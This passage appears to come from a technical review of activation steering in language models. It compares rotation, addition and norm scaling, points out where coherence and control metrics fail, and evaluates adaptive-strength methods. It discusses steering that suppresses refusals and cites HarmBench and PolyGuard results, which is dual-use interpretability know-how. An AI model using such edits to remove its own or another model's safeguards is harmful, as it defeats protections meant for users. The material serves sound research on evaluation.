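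The improvement is consistent, but the model is still badly damaged. If the unsteered model has a perplexity of 8, a multiple of 83.5 raises it to 668, which makes the model as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 668 tokens. The norm also helps less than the perplexity figures suggest. The logarithm of the perplexity multiple gives the increase in average loss per token, and moving from $\beta = 1.0$ to 1.2 removes only about 12% of that increase at targets of 0.5 and 0.7, so most of the damage comes from the angle.

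A target of 0.7 is also a poor choice for control, since it raised task scores less than a target of 0.3 did at every norm factor. A target of 0.3 raises task scores by about six points and perplexity by 70%, and changing the norm makes almost no difference. Of the four targets tested, only 0.5 has both a useful effect and a worthwhile benefit from a larger norm, but its perplexity is still six times the unsteered level.

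For weak steering, the results slightly suggest the opposite. At a target of 0.1, the smallest norm gave the largest task gain and nearly the lowest perplexity. These differences are about a point and come from one seed, so they could be noise.

Aparin and Gaintseva tabulate separate steering figures only for the 70B model, which was much more sensitive to the angle than the average model. At a target of 0.7, its perplexity multiple was 453 with the original norm and 282 with $\beta = 1.2$. At a target of 0.5, the multiple fell from 19.2 to 11.2. If all seven models have equal weight in the averages, the average multiple for the other six at 0.7 fell from about 102 to about 50, so the 70B model accounts for much of the overall average, but the multiple also fell without it.

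A larger norm helped Gemma despite the model's unusual norms. The clearest evidence is the unanimous result at 0.7, but that result doesn't show that Gemma benefited as much as the other models.

### Why a longer activation might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm reflects a token's "effective representational capacity". They argue that under strong steering, the steered concept takes up much of a fixed-length activation and leaves less room for everything else the model needs. A longer activation would provide that room.

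A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve capacity, is that a larger norm restores some of the content at right angles to $s$ that rotation shortens. In the earlier example, rotating to a target of 0.7 shrank this content from 9.95 to 7.14. Multiplying the norm by 1.2 brings it back up to 8.57, recovering about half of the loss.

The architecture puts a limit on both explanations. Suppose the later blocks write updates $R_1, R_2, \dots$ to the stream after the edit. The stream is then

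$$\beta y + R_1 + R_2 + \dots = \beta\left(y + \frac{R_1}{\beta} + \frac{R_2}{\beta} + \dots\right),$$

where $y$ is now the rotated activation at its original norm. Every block, and the final step that predicts the next token, reads the stream through a normaliser and so ignores the overall factor $\beta$. Multiplying every token's activation by 1.2 therefore has exactly the same effect as leaving the norms alone and shrinking every later update to 83% of its size, apart from rounding and a tiny constant that normalisers add for numerical safety.

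An activation's capacity depends on its length relative to the updates that follow, not on its length alone. The capacity hypothesis and the simpler account are therefore nearly the same claim, that later updates overwrite too much of the original content.

The two explanations still differ in where the benefit should stop. If the benefit came only from restoring the content, perplexity should be lowest when that content regains its original length. The capacity explanation implies no such stopping point. The table compares the factor that restores the content of a token at right angles to $s$ with how often $\beta = 1.2$ gave the lowest perplexity.

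| Target score | Factor that restores the content | Results in which β = 1.2 was best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 10 of 70 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 40 of 70 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 62 of 70 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 70 of 70 |

The general pattern fits the simpler account, since stronger rotation calls for a larger factor. But at a target of 0.5, a factor of 1.2 was best ten times as often as 1.1, although the two are almost equally far from the predicted 1.15. At 0.3, a factor of 1.2 is clearly above the predicted value and was still best most often, although the average differences were tiny. Something besides restoration may therefore contribute.

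A longer activation likely helps because the later blocks' updates are faulty. After a strong edit, each block receives an input whose direction is far from any in training, and its update may do more harm than good. Lengthening the activation would weaken the effect of those updates, even once the original content had regained its full length.

Two experiments could help decide whether faulty updates or shortened content cause the damage. The first would extend the sweep to larger factors, at least to 2, for several target scores. If restoration explains the benefit, the best factor should follow $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. The second would record the updates that later blocks write without steering and add them to the rotated activation in place of the steered ones, at the original norm. If faulty updates cause the damage, perplexity should fall sharply. If shortened content is the cause, much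 of the damage should remain until the norm rises. The recorded updates would also weaken the steering, so the test would need to measure control.

Another experiment in the study shows that the content at right angles to $s$ also affects the model's performance. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the concept score fixed but tilted this content slightly toward a direction unrelated to $s$ or to the token's own content. A tilt of 0.2 radians (11.5°) raised perplexity by 22–23% compared with ordinary rotation and lowered MMLU accuracy by just over one point. Tilting toward a direction in which activations vary a lot did the most damage, raising perplexity by 32% or 43% depending on the sign, while random directions did the least.

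After such a tilt, the original content keeps 98% of its length, so the harm probably comes mostly from what the tilt adds. Two activations with the same norm and score can evidently differ in quality, so angle and norm don't fully describe a steering edit. The ranking of direction types is tentative because it uses only two to four runs per type.

### How far the result extends

The largest factor tried was 1.2, and perplexity was still falling there at targets of 0.5 and 0.7, so the sweep does not show which factor is best for strong steering. At a target of 0.7, matched addition produces a factor of about 1.4 and has lower perplexity, which suggests that the best factor is above 1.2. Nobody seems to have published a sweep that covers this range.

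The perplexity figures measure how well a steered model predicts Wikipedia passages written by people, not how coherent its own writing is. A model steered toward favourable film reviews should assign somewhat lower probability to neutral text even if it writes well. This effect can't explain a hundredfold rise in perplexity, but it could account for part of the 70% rise at a target of 0.3. Measuring repetition and rating coherence in the generated text would show whether readers would notice the benefit of a larger norm.

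The site and depth of the edit also matter. Multiplying an activation by 1.2 at an early layer would weaken most of the network's updates, instead of only the last quarter of them. A user also can't repeat the scaling freely, because applying it at each of 28 layers would lengthen an activation about 165 times, even before the blocks add anything.

The result does not apply to edits made after the normaliser. Scaling the activations by 1.2 there lengthens every query and key in an attention block by the same factor, which multiplies their dot products by 1.44 and concentrates attention on fewer tokens.

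### Later practice

No independent group appears to have repeated the norm-factor experiment with fluency as the outcome. The closest test is in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which tried to make models answer problems without writing out their reasoning. Its main method rotates the single activation from which generation starts. In a variant, the experimenters replaced that activation with a target vector scaled to several norms. Accuracy depended far more on the vector's direction than on its norm, and fell only when the norm was a quarter of its normal value. However, the experiment edited the activation at only one token and measured correct answers, so it gives little information about fluency when steering covers a whole text.

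Some newer methods still fix the norm. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) uses COAST, Nguyen and colleagues' rival to Angular Steering. Like rotation, COAST sets the concept score to a target and keeps the norm, but it doesn't stay in the per-token plane. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it picks the one that least disturbs other features, giving more weight to directions in which activations normally have large components. This fits the tilt experiment, where disturbances in high-variance directions did the most harm. It also suggests that a well-chosen departure from the plane might improve on rotation, since the study tried only departures that were not designed to help.

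Nguyen and colleagues also question the shared target score, the other property in the grid. A token unrelated to the concept starts nearly at right angles to $s$, so a shared target turns it through a large angle. They instead multiply the target by the size of the token's own starting score, which leaves unrelated tokens almost unchanged. At a target of 0.7, every edit in the study that fixed the score turned even unrelated tokens by about 45 degrees. Smaller turns for those tokens might have prevented some of the damage that a larger norm reduced.

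*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) leaves the norm free and sets the dose as a fraction of each activation's own length:

$$x' = x + \alpha\lVert x\rVert s.$$

This edit, which isn't one of the six, makes the angle independent of the token's norm but not of its starting score. For a token at right angles to $s$, the largest dose tested, $\alpha = 1$, gives a concept score of 0.71 and multiplies the norm by 1.41, which is nearly the same result as matched addition with a target of 0.7. When starting scores are small, this simpler formula therefore gives most of the benefit of matched addition.

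## Comparing steering methods fairly

In published comparisons of steering methods, the strength of the edit often varies along with the method. Vu and Nguyen, for example, compared two rotation planes at the same target angles, so the edits differed in strength as well as in plane. A method that barely changes an activation will nearly always leave the text more fluent than one that changes it a lot. To find out whether rotation or rescaling keeps the text fluent, experimenters must compare methods at strengths that produce the same effect.

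### A test procedure

Suppose the aim is again to make film reviews more favourable, and the question is whether rotation keeps the text more coherent than addition does. A fair test has five steps:

1. Fix one direction and one site. Compute $s$ once and use it for both methods, at the same layer, on the same tokens and on the same side of the normaliser.
2. Match the methods on their effect. To isolate the geometry, choose settings that give the same average concept score, and report how much the score varies between tokens. To learn which method is more useful in practice, choose settings that produce the same share of favourable reviews. If the methods have to edit different layers, match them on behaviour, because a concept score of 0.5 can have very different effects at an early layer and a late one.
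3. Sweep the full range of strengths. Start at zero and continue until control stops rising or the text breaks down. If the best setting is the largest one tried, extend the sweep.
4. Plot control against coherence. Each setting gives one point and each method gives a curve. Compare the curves at the same level of control, since one method may be better for weak steering and the other for strong steering.
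5. Report the worst case as well as the best setting. Choose the best setting on one set of prompts and test it on another, so that a method doesn't gain from having more settings to choose from. For the worst case, count only settings that reach the required control. Otherwise addition always loses, because its coefficient has no upper limit.

The table shows how matching can reverse a ranking. All its numbers are invented.

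| Setting | Addition: favourable reviews | Addition: coherence | Rotation: favourable reviews | Rotation: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 92 | 35% | 94 |
| Medium | 70% | 84 | 50% | 88 |
| Strong | 85% | 66 | 70% | 76 |

In every row, rotation has higher coherence than addition but also less effect, so comparing them by setting would unfairly favour rotation. When both methods produce 50% favourable reviews, addition scores 92 for coherence and rotation scores 88. At 70%, addition scores 84 and rotation scores 76. The rotation sweep stops too early to compare them at 85%.

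### Where the coherence measures go wrong

Perplexity is low when text is predictable, so text that repeats in a loop has very low perplexity. In Vu and Nguyen's tests in the per-token plane, each model's lowest perplexity at any angle was between 1.22 and 1.62. A perplexity of 1.22 means that the unsteered model gave each token a probability of about 82% on average. If an answer begins with 20 tokens of ordinary text at a perplexity of 8, then repeats itself for 180 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, its overall perplexity is 1.24.

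The low values don't prove that the model was looping. In the fixed plane, where the larger models wrote coherent text, the lowest values were between 1.72 and 2.12, so fluent text might also reach 1.6. Counting repeated word sequences and reading the answers at those angles would show whether the model was looping.

Each of the other automatic measures catches only some failures. *Selective Steering* gives figures for a method it labels activation addition, but the control scores probably come from standard rotation. The table shows three of the models from that paper. The PolyGuard and HarmBench columns show the share of answers each classifier flagged, and the last column shows the compressed text's size as a share of the original.

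| Model | Refusal phrases | PolyGuard | HarmBench | Repetition | Latin characters | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 100% | 13.5% | 18% | 31% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 100% | 51.0% | 46% | 100% | 23% |

Gemma's text was almost all repetition, but it passed the language check perfectly. Qwen2.5-1.5B's text repeated much less, but most of its characters were non-Latin. The compression check flagged all three models. Under directional ablation, which did little visible damage, their text compressed to about half its size.

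The compression ratio is also biased by length, because short texts barely shrink. Averaged over all angles, selective rotation in Llama-3.1-8B had the best compression ratio of the five methods (0.71) but the worst repetition rate. The model probably gave short refusals at some angles and looped at others. Cutting all answers to the same length before compressing them would remove part of this bias.

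### Where the control measures go wrong

Searching for stock refusal phrases measures only whether those phrases appear. Gibberish contains none of them, so it counts as a complete change of behaviour, as in all three rows above. An English phrase list also misses refusals in other languages, which Llama-3.2-3B sometimes produced without a mask.

The method also misses refusals in unsteered text. Only 79% of Llama-3.2-3B's unsteered answers contained a listed phrase, yet HarmBench classified just 1% as complying. About a fifth of the answers therefore contained no listed phrase but still did not comply.

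A trained classifier can fail in a similar way. PolyGuard's high score for Qwen2.5-1.5B with every layer rotated is an example. It flagged 98% of the answers, while HarmBench flagged 31% and a general language model used as a third judge flagged 9%. The phrase search found no refusals, so the share of answers counted as changed by steering ranged from 9% to 100%, depending on the measure.

The same problem can affect harmless behaviours. A sentiment classifier may score a review that repeats "wonderful" fifty times as highly favourable. One remedy is to count an answer as a success only if it shows the behaviour and passes a minimum coherence score. Researchers can then check whether the threshold works by reading a random sample of answers at each setting.

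### Why tuned addition belongs in the test

Rotation in the per-token plane is matched addition followed by rescaling. If rotation beats addition only when addition's coefficient is badly chosen, rotation's better choice of strength may explain the whole gap. Vu and Nguyen found no gap on HarmBench when both methods were tuned.

The test should also include methods that steer some tokens less or skip them, as the gate in Spherical Steering does, but let the norm change. If these methods protect the text as well as a gated rotation does, the benefit probably comes from limiting the steering and not from preserving the norm.

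### Adapting the strength to the input

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose a separate coefficient for each token and layer. They want the strongest edit that still leaves the activation looking like one from text with the target behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Sort prompts by whether the model shows the behaviour without steering, and record the activation of each prompt's last token. The raw difference between the two group means is the steering vector $v$.
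2. Use principal component analysis to keep only the directions that account for 40% of the variation, because distances are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.
3. Measure how far an activation lies from the centre of the target group with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the group varies along it. Set the limit $\epsilon$ at the distance that contains 95% of the group.
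4. Choose the largest coefficient that keeps the steered activation within the limit:

$$\alpha = \max\{a : d(x + a v) \le \epsilon\}.$$

The squared distance is a quadratic function of $a$, so the quadratic formula gives the answer directly. If no coefficient brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest. It steers only at layers where $v$ classifies the two groups with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and missed cases) above 0.7.

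For example, suppose only one dimension remains, the target group has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the other group has mean 1. Adding $v$ once moves an activation by 4, and the limit is 6.96. A token at 1 gets a coefficient of 1.49, a token at 5 gets 0.49 and a token at 8 gets −0.26. The method therefore moves all three tokens to about 6.96, at the far edge of the target group, rather than to its centre. The limit is computed from the last tokens of prompts, but the method also steers generated tokens, whose activations may be distributed differently.

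Vogels and colleagues tested open-ended generation in six models on three behaviours: refusal, hallucination and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They measured control as the share of answers lacking the target behaviour that steering changed to show it. Averaged over the three behaviours, In-Distribution Steering scored between 0.43 and 0.64 across the models, while addition with a coefficient of 1 scored between 0.26 and 0.41. Addition had the lower average perplexity in every model.

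The refusal results favour addition more.

| Model | In-Distribution: control | In-Distribution: perplexity | Addition, α = 1: control | Addition, α = 1: perplexity | Addition, α = 1.5: control | Addition, α = 1.5: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | 7.85 | 0.93 | 6.86 | 0.69 | 8.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.78 | 3.37 | 0.79 | 3.21 | 0.66 | 3.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.63 | 6.20 | 0.73 | 5.80 | 0.05 | 7.58 |
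| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 7.87 | 0.86 | 6.06 | 0.94 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.98 | 3.54 | 0.98 | 3.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 5.39 | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.66 | 5.99 |

Addition with a coefficient of 1 had slightly or clearly better control than In-Distribution Steering in three models, and lower perplexity. In Qwen2.5-7B, control was almost the same, and addition again had lower perplexity. In-Distribution Steering had clearly better control only in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

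Vogels and colleagues tried only two coefficients for addition, too few to find its best setting. In Llama-3.2-1B, control over refusal fell from 0.73 at the smaller coefficient to 0.05 at the larger, so the best value may lie below 1. For myopic reward in Llama-3.1-8B, the larger coefficient raised control from 0.17 to 0.40 and perplexity stayed at 3.68, so an even larger one might have closed much of the gap to In-Distribution Steering, which scored 0.68 with a perplexity of 3.87.

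The methods also differed in how much they steered. In Gemma-2-2B, the average coefficient over all layers and tokens was between 0.12 and 0.33 for In-Distribution Steering, but only 0.08 for addition with a coefficient of 1, which implies that addition edited only about one in twelve layer and token positions. The methods therefore differed in where they steered as well as in how they chose the strength.

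Another baseline, MERA, uses a calibrated threshold to determine which activations to steer and how strongly. It did badly on refusal, with a perplexity of up to 27.5. But Vogels and colleagues calibrated its threshold on a spam-filtering dataset, so poor tuning may partly explain this.

A negative control score needs careful interpretation because it measures the share of initially correct answers that steering spoiled. If steering reduces the share of answers with the target behaviour from 2% to 0%, the score is −1, although only 2% of all answers changed.

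Vogels and colleagues used the same In-Distribution Steering settings for every model and behaviour, which is a practical advantage. Their results support the method's convenience better than the claim that it gives more control than tuned addition at the same fluency.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tuned addition more thoroughly. They used system prompts to tell Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B to give dishonest or dismissive answers, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

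They trained a logistic regression classifier to separate good responses from bad ones. Its weights give the steering direction, and its decision boundary gives a threshold $m$ for the component $p = \langle x, s\rangle$. They compared plain addition with two edits that act only if $p < m$:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection sets $p$ to $\mu + \alpha\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the good responses along $s$.
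- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection adds $2\alpha(m-p)$ to $p$, so $\alpha = 1$ reflects the activation across the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 2 and the target is 5. Target projection moves tokens at 1 and 1.9 to 5, while mirror projection with $\alpha = 1$ moves them to 3 and 2.1, respectively. Both leave a token at 2.1 unchanged, so mirror projection avoids a jump at the threshold. None of the three edits preserves the norm.

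For each method, Herbster and colleagues looked for the setting with the highest trait score that kept coherence to at least 90% of a well-prompted model's. They swept all 80 layers of Llama and five to seven coefficients per method. A language model scored both trait and coherence from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for Llama with steering applied to both the prompt and the answer.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
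|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, addition | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, target projection | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Tuned addition roughly matched target projection and had higher trait scores than mirror projection. For honesty, though, both adaptive methods did best at the largest coefficient tried, so larger coefficients might have improved them. The choice of which tokens to steer mattered more than the choice of method. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, honesty fell to 38 with addition and to 42 with each adaptive method.

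Addition did worse in tests not shown in the table, lowering scores on all three general benchmarks even at its best settings. Its results also fell sharply after small changes in layer or coefficient. Mirror projection preserved the benchmark scores best. Target projection lost accuracy when steering Llama toward honesty, because many neutral tokens fell near or below the threshold and the method edited them too.

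The experimenters also ran conversations of 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion. Addition led to the most repetition of text from earlier turns, and mirror projection to the least. With addition, coherence declined over the compassion conversations, which would not have shown up in a test of single answers. Repetition also grows in unsteered conversations, so the experimenters reported an unsteered baseline at each turn.

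Longer answers were another warning sign. Strong addition toward compassion raised the average length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024, so many answers probably ran on until the limit cut them off. The study measured cross-entropy over only the first 50 tokens, which makes answers of different lengths comparable but would miss a repetitive loop that starts later.

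Given these results, norm-preserving methods need to be compared with a gated method that lets the norm change. Herbster and colleagues didn't test rotation, so it is still unclear whether restoring the norm would improve either adaptive method.

### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The text repeats itself | The edit is too strong, so tokens become alike and later updates count for less | Lower the strength. If repetition remains at weak settings, try another layer or recompute the direction from different texts. To test the norm, compare addition with and without rescaling at the same concept score. |
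| The text mixes languages | The direction or rotation plane overlaps with what the model uses to represent language, especially in a small model | Compute the difference of means between texts in the two languages and measure its cosine with each steering axis. Then try a mask or fewer layers. |
| The text is fluent but the behaviour doesn't change | The edit is too small, the gate skips most tokens, or later blocks undo the change | Measure the concept score just after the edit and again at later layers. If it never rises, check the code, the gate and the cap of a fixed plane. If it rises and then falls, steer more layers. If it stays high, try another direction. |
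| Refusal phrases disappear but classifiers disagree | The text has broken down | Read a sample of answers and measure repetition before counting any as successes. |
| Perplexity is unusually low | The model is looping, or it is writing easily predicted text | Count repeated word sequences and check whether answers reach the length limit. |
| Single answers are good but conversations deteriorate | The model copies from its own steered text | Measure repetition across turns against an unsteered conversation. |
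| The text is coherent but benchmark scores fall | The method edits tokens unrelated to the behaviour | Measure how many tokens of ordinary text the method changes, and by how much. |
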